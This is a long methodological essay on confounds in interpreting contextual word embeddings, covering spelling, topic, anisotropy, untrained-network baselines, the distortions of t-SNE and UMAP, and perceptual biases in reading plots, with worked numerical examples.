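Once spelling is out of the way, other confounds can take over. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, trained ELMo on American texts from the 1960s to the 2000s after converting every word to a lower-case lemma. They measured how much the vectors of 690 words changed from one decade to the next. None of the ten largest changes was a clear case of a word gaining or losing a sense. The researchers then read about 20 sentences from each visible cluster to find out what had formed it:

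- "Indirectly" had a cluster of 27 sentences about executives' shareholdings, all from one text.
- "Mg" had a cluster of recipes with the phrase "mg cholesterol", which never occurs in the corpus before the 1990s.
- "Banish" had a cluster of sentences about a character called Banish, from a 1996 novel that the corpus includes almost in full.
- "Phone" had three clusters, in which it was a subject ("the phone rang"), an object ("grabbed the phone") or part of a compound ("phone number").

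Kutuzov and colleagues worked out these causes after seeing the clusters, and they don't claim that their grouping is the only possible one. But a few are easy to confirm from the corpus, and any of them could produce a false match with sense labels. For example, clusters that follow grammatical role will match the senses of any word whose senses favour different roles.

Topic is harder to rule out. *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery* (2021) describes the German word *Angriffswaffe* (offensive weapon), which referred to swords and spears in older texts and to nuclear weapons in newer ones. Annotators' judgements put all its uses in one group, but both models in the study indicated a change of meaning.

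Variety of context can have a similar effect. Ethayarajh (2019) found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that the vectors for "the", "of" and "to" are among the most variable in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, although these words don't have many distinct meanings. Widely scattered vectors for "run" are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that it has several senses.

### Parts of speech or word endings?

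El-Assady and colleagues observed that lower layers emphasise part of speech, and the audit of BERT suggests that word endings could explain this. In English, a word's ending often indicates its part of speech. Most words in "-ed" are verb forms or adjectives, and most words in "-tion" are nouns. RoBERTa's stored vectors form some clusters of words with the same ending before any context has influenced them. A low layer could therefore show clear blocks of nouns and verbs without using the rest of the sentence.

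The word "runs" can help show whether a layer groups words by spelling or by part of speech, because it is a plural noun in "three runs" and a verb in "she runs". If the layer groups by spelling or endings, all instances of "runs" will be in one cluster. If it groups by part of speech, the verbs will be in a separate cluster with "ran" and "wrote", which have different endings. A researcher can collect several hundred instances of "runs", "plays" and "cuts" and score every layer separately. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) notes that contextual vectors improve tagging especially for words like these, which can have several parts of speech.

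Testing on new words is a weaker safeguard. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) trained a part-of-speech probe on a DeBERTa model and tested it on words absent from the probe's training data, so the probe could not rely on memorising each word's usual tag. It was right about 90 percent of the time, and part-of-speech information was present from around layer 3. But the probe could still have used word endings, such as an "-ing" learned from "walking" and applied to "jumping".

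Evidence from comparing uses of the same spelling suggests that some of the match with grammar is real. *LayerFlow* showed that BERT's middle layers divide instances of "active" by their grammatical role. Ma and colleagues found homonyms such as "fly" easier to separate when their meanings belonged to different parts of speech. Spelling cannot explain either result. But neither result shows grammatical groups at layer 1, where BERT's clusters followed spelling almost completely.

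### A shared direction and a few dominant coordinates

The distance measure can also introduce a confound. In many models, all the vectors share a large component, so they all lie far to one side of the origin. Suppose a noun is at (1, 0) and a verb is at (−1, 0). They point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Adding 10 to both second coordinates gives (1, 10) and (−1, 10), whose cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. The straight-line distance between them is still 2, but by cosine they are now almost identical.

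Ethayarajh measured this effect, called anisotropy, by averaging the cosine between randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine of 0.95 between two instances of "run" indicates close similarity if random words average 0, but if random words average 0.99, the two instances are less alike than two random words usually are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average from the similarity scores at that layer.

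Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports values from 0.491 for a version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 for a version of Gemma-3 1B, so raw cosines from different models are not directly comparable. Subtracting the average vector removes most of the effect. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), this step lowered the average cosine between k-means centres in Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002.

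The shared direction may affect a result by Scott and colleagues, who found that a word's two uses move closer together in late layers. They used raw cosine distance, and random words in GPT-2 also move closer together in those layers, according to Ethayarajh's figures. Scott and colleagues argue against this explanation, citing evidence that vectors in GPT-type models are most crowded in the middle layers, where they found the two uses furthest apart. That evidence conflicts with Ethayarajh's figures for GPT-2. Ma and colleagues corrected for the similarity of random words and still found the clearest separation in GPT-2 Small at layer 9 of 12, so some of the late decline in separation is probably real.

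Coordinates that vary far more than the rest cause a different problem, because they also determine which vectors count as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call these coordinates rogue dimensions. They computed the cosine for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, deleted the coordinate that contributed most, and computed it again. At layer 11 of BERT, the new values explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the old ones, so one coordinate out of 768 had almost entirely determined which tokens counted as similar.

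These coordinates often responded to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for other tokens. A "Run" that opens a text may therefore cluster with other opening words, whatever its part of speech. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, another model of that period.

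Timkey and van Schijndel tested four corrections by comparing cosines with human ratings of word similarity.

| Correction | What it does | Effect on the match with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | Moves the centre of the cloud to the origin | Better in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Standardising | Also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation | Better almost everywhere except BERT's early layers; the best method overall |
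| Removing top directions | Subtracts the mean and deletes the seven directions of greatest variation | Generally better, but still poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Ranking | Replaces each value with its rank within the vector | Better in all layers, but often less than the two methods above |

After correction, late layers matched the ratings about as well as middle layers, or better. Their apparent decline had come from the distance measure. The test used one averaged vector per word, so it does not show how much the corrections help separate instances of the same word. Laicher and colleagues do not mention such a correction, and the influence of spelling at layer 12 might change after standardising.

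Deleting directions can also remove information. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested sentence embeddings from 19 models. In nine of them, a single coordinate held more than 1 percent of the variance, and in GPT-2 it held 41 percent. For these nine, deleting the ten strongest directions raised the average correlation between cosine and labelled sentence similarity from 0.324 to 0.417. Deleting ten random directions barely changed how cosine compared with other measures. In the other ten models, deleting the strongest directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information.

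If the difference between nouns and verbs were one of the strongest directions in a sample of "run", deleting that direction would destroy the structure the researcher was looking for. She should therefore choose the correction before seeing the tags. She can reasonably base the choice on the share of variance in the largest coordinate, which she can compute without labels.

### A procedure for testing rival explanations

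After choosing a correction, the researcher can test the remaining explanations in four steps:

1. Label every instance for spelling, position, source and topic. Score the frozen clusters against each labelling, and compare the results with both of Laicher and colleagues' baselines.
2. Repeat the analysis with instances of one word form.
3. If the question concerns many words, compare instances only with others of the same word.
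4. Repeat the whole analysis with an untrained copy of the network.

### Holding the form fixed: "current" in three subjects

Marques and colleagues designed their toolkit around "bridge forms", single spellings that have different senses in different subjects, such as "current" in electric current, current account and ocean current. The toolkit collects the introductions of Wikipedia articles in categories for electricity, finance and physical geography, and extracts the vector of "current" at every layer. Because all instances share one stored vector, the silhouette between any two subjects should be close to 0 at the lookup stage and can rise only through context.

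The lookup stage is a useful check because the instances may not all share a stored vector. The toolkit's search ignores capitalisation, but many models have separate vocabulary entries for "Current" and "current". If one subject had more capitalised instances than another, the groups would differ before the model had processed any context.

This design uses the subject of each article in place of sense labels from annotators, so "the current government" in a finance article counts as the financial sense. Marques and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A greater problem is that the article's subject can itself be the confound. Articles about electricity and oceans differ in most of their vocabulary, so even a word with one meaning, such as "important", may have different vectors in each. Running the same comparison on several such words would show how much separation topic produces by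 itself. The manual reports no results for particular models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A researcher can use annotated sentences to vary topic and sense separately. An article about electricity might mention both the charge on an electron and the charge on a customer's bill. If the customer's charge is closer to a bank charge in a finance article than to the electron's charge, sense has more influence than topic. If it is closer to the electron's charge, clusters of "charge" could match sense labels mainly because each sense usually comes with its own topic.

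### Comparing instances within a word

One spelling gives a clean test but says little about the rest of the vocabulary. To use many words without letting their identity form the clusters, a researcher can subtract each word's average vector from all its instances:

x′ = x − mean of all instances of the same word

Every word then has its centre at the origin, and only differences between its own instances remain.

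Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings*, applied this idea to an older kind of embedding that gives a lemma one vector for each grammatical relation, such as "dog" as the subject of a verb. They subtracted each lemma's average vector to remove word identity, then compared the average vectors of the relations. Relations with similar vectors still tended to link lemmas to words of similar parts of speech, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.60 in four versions of the embeddings. The correlations for the lemmas' own parts of speech were slightly negative, at about −0.1, so the remaining groups reflected the grammar of the connected words.

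The method can mislead when words differ in their proportions of each tag. Suppose all nouns are at 1 and all verbs at 0 along the direction that separates them. If 80 percent of the instances of "run" are nouns, its average is 0.8, and subtracting that average moves its nouns to 0.2 and its verbs to −0.8. If only 20 percent of the instances of "play" are nouns, its nouns move to 0.8 and its verbs to −0.2. A noun instance of "run" is now closer to the verb "play" (0.4 away) than to the noun "play" (0.6 away), although the original vectors separated nouns from verbs perfectly.

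Sampling equal numbers of noun and verb uses of each word avoids this distortion. Whoever draws the sample needs to see the tags, so it should be someone other than the analyst. Alternatively, the analyst can cluster each word separately and average the scores.

### Repeating the analysis with an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text but can still appear to contain grammar. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) trained classifiers on random word vectors and found that they tagged words as accurately as a rule that gives each word its most common tag. A random vector is enough to identify a word, so the classifier can learn that word's usual tag. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that classifiers trained on randomised versions of two multilingual models did better than always giving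 the most common answer, mostly by recognising words, but far worse than classifiers trained on the original models.

The 2018 study used two-layer networks that processed words in sequence. In nearly all the trained models, the first layer was better than the second for part-of-speech tagging. The same was true of untrained models, so the lower layer's advantage in these networks came partly from the architecture. This may not hold for clusters in a transformer, but a researcher who finds parts of speech in BERT's lower layers can make the same comparison with an untrained model.

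A third copy of the network helps to locate the source of a match. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) kept the trained word vectors at the bottom of ELMo and replaced the layers above them with random matrices. In a check on BERT, the comparison would work as follows:

- If the fully random copy matches the tags as well as the trained model, spelling and the surrounding words are enough to explain the match.
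- If the match appears once the copy has trained word vectors, it may come from what the model learned about each word in isolation, including its ending.
- If only the fully trained model produces the match, its layers have learned to use context in a way that separates the tags.

The comparison is still needed when all instances have the same spelling. Even random layers mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, and "run" often follows "to" as a verb and "a" as a noun. An untrained network might therefore partly separate the two uses. The untrained network's score also varies with its random weights, so the researcher should repeat the analysis with perhaps 20 untrained copies and check whether the trained model scores higher than all of them.

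## When is a visible pattern produced by the picture or the viewer?

A projection can show wide gaps between groups whose embeddings are almost equally far apart, and a program that reorders a matrix can arrange random numbers into blocks. Colouring the points by tag also gives the viewer groups to look for. These effects arise after the model has produced its vectors, so controls for spelling or topic do not detect them.

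### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

Two popular projection methods, t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018), try to keep each instance close to its nearest neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation for t-SNE. The program first converts the distances from each instance i into the probability that i would choose j as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

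The sum runs over all instances except i. The program sets the width σᵢ separately for each instance, so that every instance has the same effective number of neighbours. The researcher chooses this number, which is known as the perplexity. The program then combines the two directions, with n as the number of instances:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Pairs of points in the picture, at positions y, get values from a different formula, in which the sum runs over all pairs of different points:

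qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

Finally, t-SNE moves the points to make the q values as similar as possible to the p values, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

These formulas explain why the distance between two groups in the picture means little. If σ is 1, an instance 1 unit away has a weight of 0.61 before the division. At 5 units the weight is 0.000004, and at 10 units it is practically 0. Pairs with a p close to 0 add almost nothing to C, so a group 10 units away may end up no further away in the picture than a group 5 units away. The groups' positions in the picture depend largely on where the points started.

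A group's size in the picture is an unreliable measure of its spread because σ adapts to each instance. If the nouns are 0.1 apart and the verbs 1 apart, the program uses a σ ten times as large for the verbs, so the two groups get the same p values and cover similar areas.

The gaps can be too wide because the weights fall off more slowly with distance in the picture than in the original space. With σ = 1, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1.2 in the original space and 1.0 in the picture. A weight of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 3.0 in the original space and 9.9 in the picture. If we ignore the sums in the denominators, a pair that was 2.6 times as far apart as another in the original space becomes about 10 times as far apart in the picture.

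UMAP starts from a list of each instance's nearest neighbours. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods to a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes its clusters more compact. The paper also warns that both methods can exaggerate separation. In a projection of human genetic data, for example, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between the two. Similarly, gerunds and other uses of "run" that fall between noun and verb could end up inside one of the two groups, leaving a gap where the data change gradually.

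### One picture from very different distances

Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE picture does not reveal how well separated the original clusters are. Their proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant to all squared distances does not change the first formula's value, because the constant cancels out of the fraction.

Suppose that two noun instances of "run" are always 1 unit apart, as are two verb instances, and that a noun and a verb are always 2 units apart. The squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives distances of √101 ≈ 10.05 and √104 ≈ 10.20, so a noun and a verb go from being twice as far apart as two nouns to only 1.5 percent farther apart. The silhouette falls from 0.50 to 0.01, but t-SNE can produce identical pictures from both datasets.

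Any dataset has "impostors" with the same t-SNE pictures and a silhouette arbitrarily close to 0. Bergam and colleagues built an impostor for measurements of 2,638 cells. Its t-SNE picture was almost indistinguishable from the original's, but heat maps of the distance matrices showed much weaker clusters in the impostor.

A small change in the data can also alter the picture completely. Researchers took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by about 1 percent. Different changes produced very different pictures. The researchers chose these changes deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary noise has this effect.

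In another experiment, adding one point at the average of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions hid two real clusters. In so many dimensions, a point in the middle is closer to most points than they are to each other, so it became their nearest neighbour and drew them together in the picture. The researchers tried a similar attack on RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 specially constructed points could halve the topics' silhouette score in the t-SNE picture.

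Despite these results, a t-SNE cluster can still be real. An impostor keeps the original ranking of distances, so each instance has the same nearest neighbours. If the groups in a picture match the tags, that can still be evidence that neighbours tend to share a tag. But the picture cannot show how much closer neighbours are to each other than to the other instances. The added constant can change a UMAP picture, but in the researchers' preliminary tests, UMAP's pictures of the real and impostor cells also looked similar.

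### Points that jump across a gap

In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) examine how a single point moves when its original vector changes. They hold the other points fixed and place this one wherever it fits best. If a researcher gradually moved a vector from a typical noun use of "run" to a typical verb use, a faithful projection would move the point smoothly from one group to the other. Liu and colleagues found that the point can jump instead, and they distinguish two kinds of jump.

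The first kind exaggerates the separation between clusters by placing points that belong between them on one side or the other. A perturbation score detects it by measuring how far a point moves in the picture after a moderate change to its vector. A high score for a gerund would suggest that its place among the nouns is unreliable.

The second kind breaks a continuous cloud into small false groups, especially at low perplexity. A singularity score detects this by measuring how much a tiny change moves a point. The researcher can raise the perplexity until these scores level off. Neither score uses the tags, so choosing the settings this way keeps the check label-free.

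Other diagnostics compare the projection with a projection of scrambled data. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a diagnostic that flags individual points with doubtful positions and uses the number of flagged points to choose the projection's settings.

### What researchers use these pictures for

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers that present tools for exploring data visually, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Jeon and colleagues sorted the papers' uses of projections into seven tasks and used earlier evaluations to decide which methods suit each task. The table applies their conclusions to "run". MDS (multidimensional scaling) is designed to preserve all distances.

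| Task | Example | More suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Finding neighbours | Which uses are most like this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding outliers | Is any use unlike all the others? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding clusters | Which uses form groups? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Comparing distances between points | Is this use closer to the first example or the second? | PCA, MDS |
| Judging how well classes separate | How distinct are nouns and verbs? | PCA, MDS |
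| Comparing distances between clusters | Is baseball closer to cricket or to politics? | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing densities | Do verb uses vary more than noun uses? | PCA, MDS |

Papers mostly used suitable methods for the first three tasks, but did so much less often for the other four. About 44 percent of the papers gave no specific reason for their choice of method. The fifth task, judging how well classes separate, matters most here because researchers are doing it when they colour a t-SNE plot by tag and look for a gap.

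The review counts a paper as misusing a method if the method does not suit the task, whatever the settings. This rule is coarse, but almost none of the papers reported their settings. By the same rule, around half of the papers that used PCA or MDS misused them too. The figures also come from only one field. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found that PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP in biology, chemistry, physics and business.

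The table's entry on outliers conflicts with Bergam and colleagues, who conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting them. They proved that no t-SNE picture can show one point extremely far from all the others. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. Jeon and colleagues rely on a user study in which people found outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. The two results may concern different kinds of outlier, but a researcher looking for strange uses of "run" should also measure the original distances.

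Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who regularly use projections. Eight had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get an interpretable or attractive picture with well-separated groups, and four of the 12 had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise a less familiar method. The sample was small and partly recruited through one university, but hand-tuning like this can let tags influence which picture is chosen without anyone recording it.

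### The case for these projections

De Bodt and colleagues, including UMAP co-developer Leland McInnes, defend t-SNE and UMAP as tools for finding unexpected patterns, which researchers then test by other means. They projected 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a 768-number vector from a language model. Both methods showed many groups with recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. PCA produced a blur because its two directions contained only 6.6 percent of the variance.

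They also measured quality on this dataset and three others from biology. For local quality, they calculated what fraction of each point's ten nearest neighbours remained among its ten nearest in the picture. For global quality, they correlated distances in the picture with the original distances. On all four datasets, t-SNE had the best local quality, and PCA and MDS had the best global quality.

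The property behind the impostor datasets may also explain some of this success. In many dimensions, unrelated variation can add a similar amount to every squared distance, making all points seem about equally far apart. MDS fails to reproduce those nearly equal distances. Adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change t-SNE's output, so t-SNE can still use the small differences that identify neighbours. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this possible benefit. However, a viewer cannot tell from the plot how small the differences were.

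Critics doubt that t-SNE and UMAP pictures are useful even for exploration. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that nobody knows in advance which properties of the data the pictures will preserve, so a striking feature may be an arbitrary distortion. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the critics used inadequate measures of quality. They concede that the pictures do not preserve distances, but find that they preserve information about neighbours and classes.

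Both sides therefore agree that distances in the picture are unreliable, which is what matters for a label-free check. A t-SNE plot of "run" may help a researcher notice duplicate sentences or a group of instances from one document, but she still needs the original vectors to find out how well nouns and verbs separate. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) similarly recommends that researchers validate UMAP's patterns experimentally.

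### Blocks in reordered noise

Reordering leaves the distances unchanged, whereas a projection distorts them. But the program puts small distances near the diagonal whatever the data, so dark cells can form blocks even if the distances are pure noise.

Suppose the distances between 100 instances are random and independent, and a heat map shows every distance below the median as dark. Any nine instances have 36 distances between them, and the chance that all 36 are dark is 1 in 2³⁶, or about 1 in 69 billion. But there are 1.9 trillion ways to choose nine instances out of 100, so the heat map should contain about 28 such sets. If the rows and columns are ordered to keep one of these sets together, the heat map will show a solid dark block of nine rows. Ordering programs may not find the largest sets, but there should also be about 36,000 entirely dark sets of six.

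Reordering affects the cells next to the diagonal even more. Suppose the random distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a simple program starts at any instance and always moves to the nearest unused one. Its first step chooses the smallest of 99 distances, which is 0.01 on average. Later steps have fewer distances to choose from, so neighbours in the whole order are on average 0.04 apart, compared with 0.5 before reordering.

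Distances between random vectors can mislead in a similar way, even though they are not independent. If each of 768 coordinates comes from a standard normal distribution, the distances average about 39 with a standard deviation of only 1. If the software stretches the colour scale to fit this narrow range, reordering can make these small differences look like structure.

The control is to reorder random data of the same size, with a similar distribution of distances:

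1. Generate a random dataset with as many instances as the real one.
2. Reorder its distance matrix with the same algorithm and draw it with the same colour scale.
3. Calculate a measure of structure, such as the average distance within blocks, using the same rule for block boundaries.
4. Repeat this 99 times and count how often the random data score at least as well as the real data.

The result depends on how the researcher generates the random data. The easiest way is to shuffle the distances in the real table, which preserves their distribution exactly. But shuffling can produce distances that are geometrically impossible. If a is 0.2 from b and b is 0.2 from c, the Euclidean distance between a and c can be at most 0.4, but in a shuffled table it might be 0.9. Almost any real dataset will therefore look more orderly than its shuffled table, even if it has no groups.

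A stricter control draws random vectors from a single normal distribution with the same average and correlations between coordinates as the embeddings. The resulting cloud is stretched in the same directions as the real one, though the distances between its points will not be distributed in exactly the same way. If the real matrix looks more orderly than the shuffled tables but no more orderly than matrices made from these clouds, the embeddings probably vary gradually without forming separate groups.

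The benchmark by Zhu and colleagues has about 8.5 million artificial matrices. Each began with one of four patterns, and a program then added noise or swapped rows. Because every matrix started with a pattern, the benchmark does not show how often noise alone produces convincing blocks.

### What the viewer adds

De Bodt and colleagues explain that people find scatter plots easy to read because they automatically assume that nearby objects are similar and objects in separate areas are distinct. The same habit leads to the clustering illusion, in which people see clusters in random arrangements.

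Colouring the points by tag can strengthen the illusion. Suppose that 80 percent of the instances of "run" are nouns and that their positions are unrelated to their tags. A region of ten points will contain only nouns about 11 percent of the time. A plot with 30 such regions would therefore have about three containing only nouns, and a viewer looking for noun clusters would mistake them for real ones.

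Counting neighbours is a better test than looking at a plot, because nobody can judge by eye how much agreement to expect by chance. For each instance, the researcher can find the ten nearest neighbours in the original space and count how many have the same tag. If 80 percent of the instances are nouns and the rest share one other tag, the average agreement expected by chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent, rather than 50 percent.

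The source of the colours matters too. In the Wikipedia example, de Bodt and colleagues coloured the paragraphs by clusters that a program had found in the UMAP picture itself, so the picture was certain to show compact regions of one colour. A language model then named the clusters, which de Bodt and colleagues say serve only to annotate the picture. A large group drawn last may also hide a small one, so they suggest drawing the points in random order.

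De Bodt and colleagues say that experiments on how people read projections are rare. In one they cite, novices preferred pictures with gradual structure, while experts adapted their preference to the dataset. In another, people preferred eye-catching projections, and how eye-catching a projection was depended partly on how clearly its classes separated. Two of the eight specialists whom Jeon and colleagues interviewed suggested that such a preference helps explain the popularity of t-SNE and UMAP.

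People can also disagree about how many clusters a plot contains. If one viewer divides 100 points into two groups of 50 and another splits each of those in half, the ARI between them is only 0.49, even though their boundaries don't conflict. The visible groups also depend on the projection method. On the Wikipedia data, UMAP emphasised broad topics, and t-SNE emphasised smaller ones such as individual countries. A researcher who relies on visual grouping should ask several people to draw boundaries on an uncoloured plot and report how well they agree.

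A viewer can also judge a cluster by a few memorable examples instead of counting. A cluster that contains "a run on the bank" and "a run on the pound" looks like the financial sense of "run", even if the other 38 instances are about sports. Reading ten randomly chosen instances from each cluster gives a fairer impression than quoting the two that fit best.

### The line-up test

Buja and colleagues in 2009, and Wickham and colleagues in 2010, proposed a way to test whether a visible pattern is stronger than chance. As in a police line-up, the viewer has to pick the real plot from a set of decoys. For an ordered matrix of "run" with a strip of coloured tags beside it, the test works as follows:

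1. The researcher orders the matrix without the tags and fixes the order.
2. A program makes 19 decoys by shuffling the tags among the instances. The matrix stays the same in every picture, and only the strip of tags changes.
3. The program places the real picture at a random position among the decoys.
4. A viewer who has not seen the real picture chooses the one in which the tags follow the blocks most closely.

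If the tags are unrelated to the order, all 20 pictures are equally likely to look most convincing, so the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. A correct choice therefore has a p-value of 0.05. If the sample contains several word forms, the program should shuffle tags only within each form, as in the numerical test.

Using more viewers makes the result less dependent on one person's eyesight or attention, but their choices are not independent evidence, because a real picture that looks convincing by luck will look convincing to all of them. Suppose five viewers each see the real picture among a different set of 19 decoys, and all choose correctly. With 95 decoys in total, the chance that the real picture is the most convincing of all 96 by luck is 1/96, or about 0.01. Multiplying the five viewers' probabilities would give 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million, which is far too low.

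This line-up tests whether the blocks match the tags, not whether the blocks are real. To test the blocks, the researcher removes the strip of tags and uses 19 reordered matrices of random data as decoys. The same method works for projections if the researcher runs t-SNE or UMAP on every random dataset with the same settings. It also helps viewers to see a set of decoys alone first, so they learn how much structure noise can appear to have. They should then judge a line-up with new decoys.

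For a simple pattern, such as neighbours that share a tag, a count and a permutation test are quicker than a line-up and more sensitive to small effects. A line-up is most useful for patterns that are easy to see but hard to define in advance.

### Displaying the error and measuring in the original space

Some tools display a projection's errors along with the projection. One of them, *LayerFlow*, distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: the reduction to two dimensions, the way the plot represents the result, and the viewer's interpretation. It outlines clusters found in the picture and clusters found in the original vectors, so a user can see where they differ. It also displays distances from both spaces and draws lines from an instance to its nearest neighbours in the original space, so a long line shows that the projection has placed two neighbours far apart.

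Two of its error measures compare the neighbours in the picture with the original clusters. Suppose a sample has 100 instances, and one of them belongs to an original cluster with 20 other members. The program collects 20 neighbours for that instance by following a tree of short links between the points in the picture. If 15 of them belong to the original cluster, 5 of the 20 other members are missing, a false negative rate of 25 percent. The other 5 neighbours come from the 79 instances outside the cluster, a false positive rate of about 6 percent.

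These displays also have weaknesses. *LayerFlow* uses cosine distance to find clusters in the two-dimensional picture as well as in the original space. Points at (1, 1) and (10, 10) therefore count as identical although they are far apart on the screen. Cosine distance depends on where the origin is, and in a UMAP picture that position has no meaning, so the cluster outlines may not follow the groups that a viewer sees. The tool also lists each cluster's most common properties, including part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger. Listing "noun" as the most common tag means little in a sample where 80 percent of the instances are nouns.

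*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a newer tool that shows where a t-SNE or UMAP plot has distorted distances. Researchers can use such displays to see which parts of a plot not to trust, but the displays do not measure how well the embeddings match the tags.

That measurement has to use the original vectors, as in the toolkit by Marques and colleagues. De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering or classifying points by their positions in a two-dimensional projection, because the projection's errors will affect the results. These errors can be so large that two groups in the impostor datasets have a silhouette of 1 in the picture and almost 0 in the original space.

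Some researchers cluster the data after UMAP has reduced it to between 5 and 10 dimensions. De Bodt and colleagues call the results promising but say the approach needs more validation. A researcher who uses it should also cluster the original vectors and report both scores. If uses of "run" separate into nouns and verbs only after UMAP, the reduction may have removed irrelevant variation or exaggerated a slight difference, and agreement with the tags is not enough to show which.
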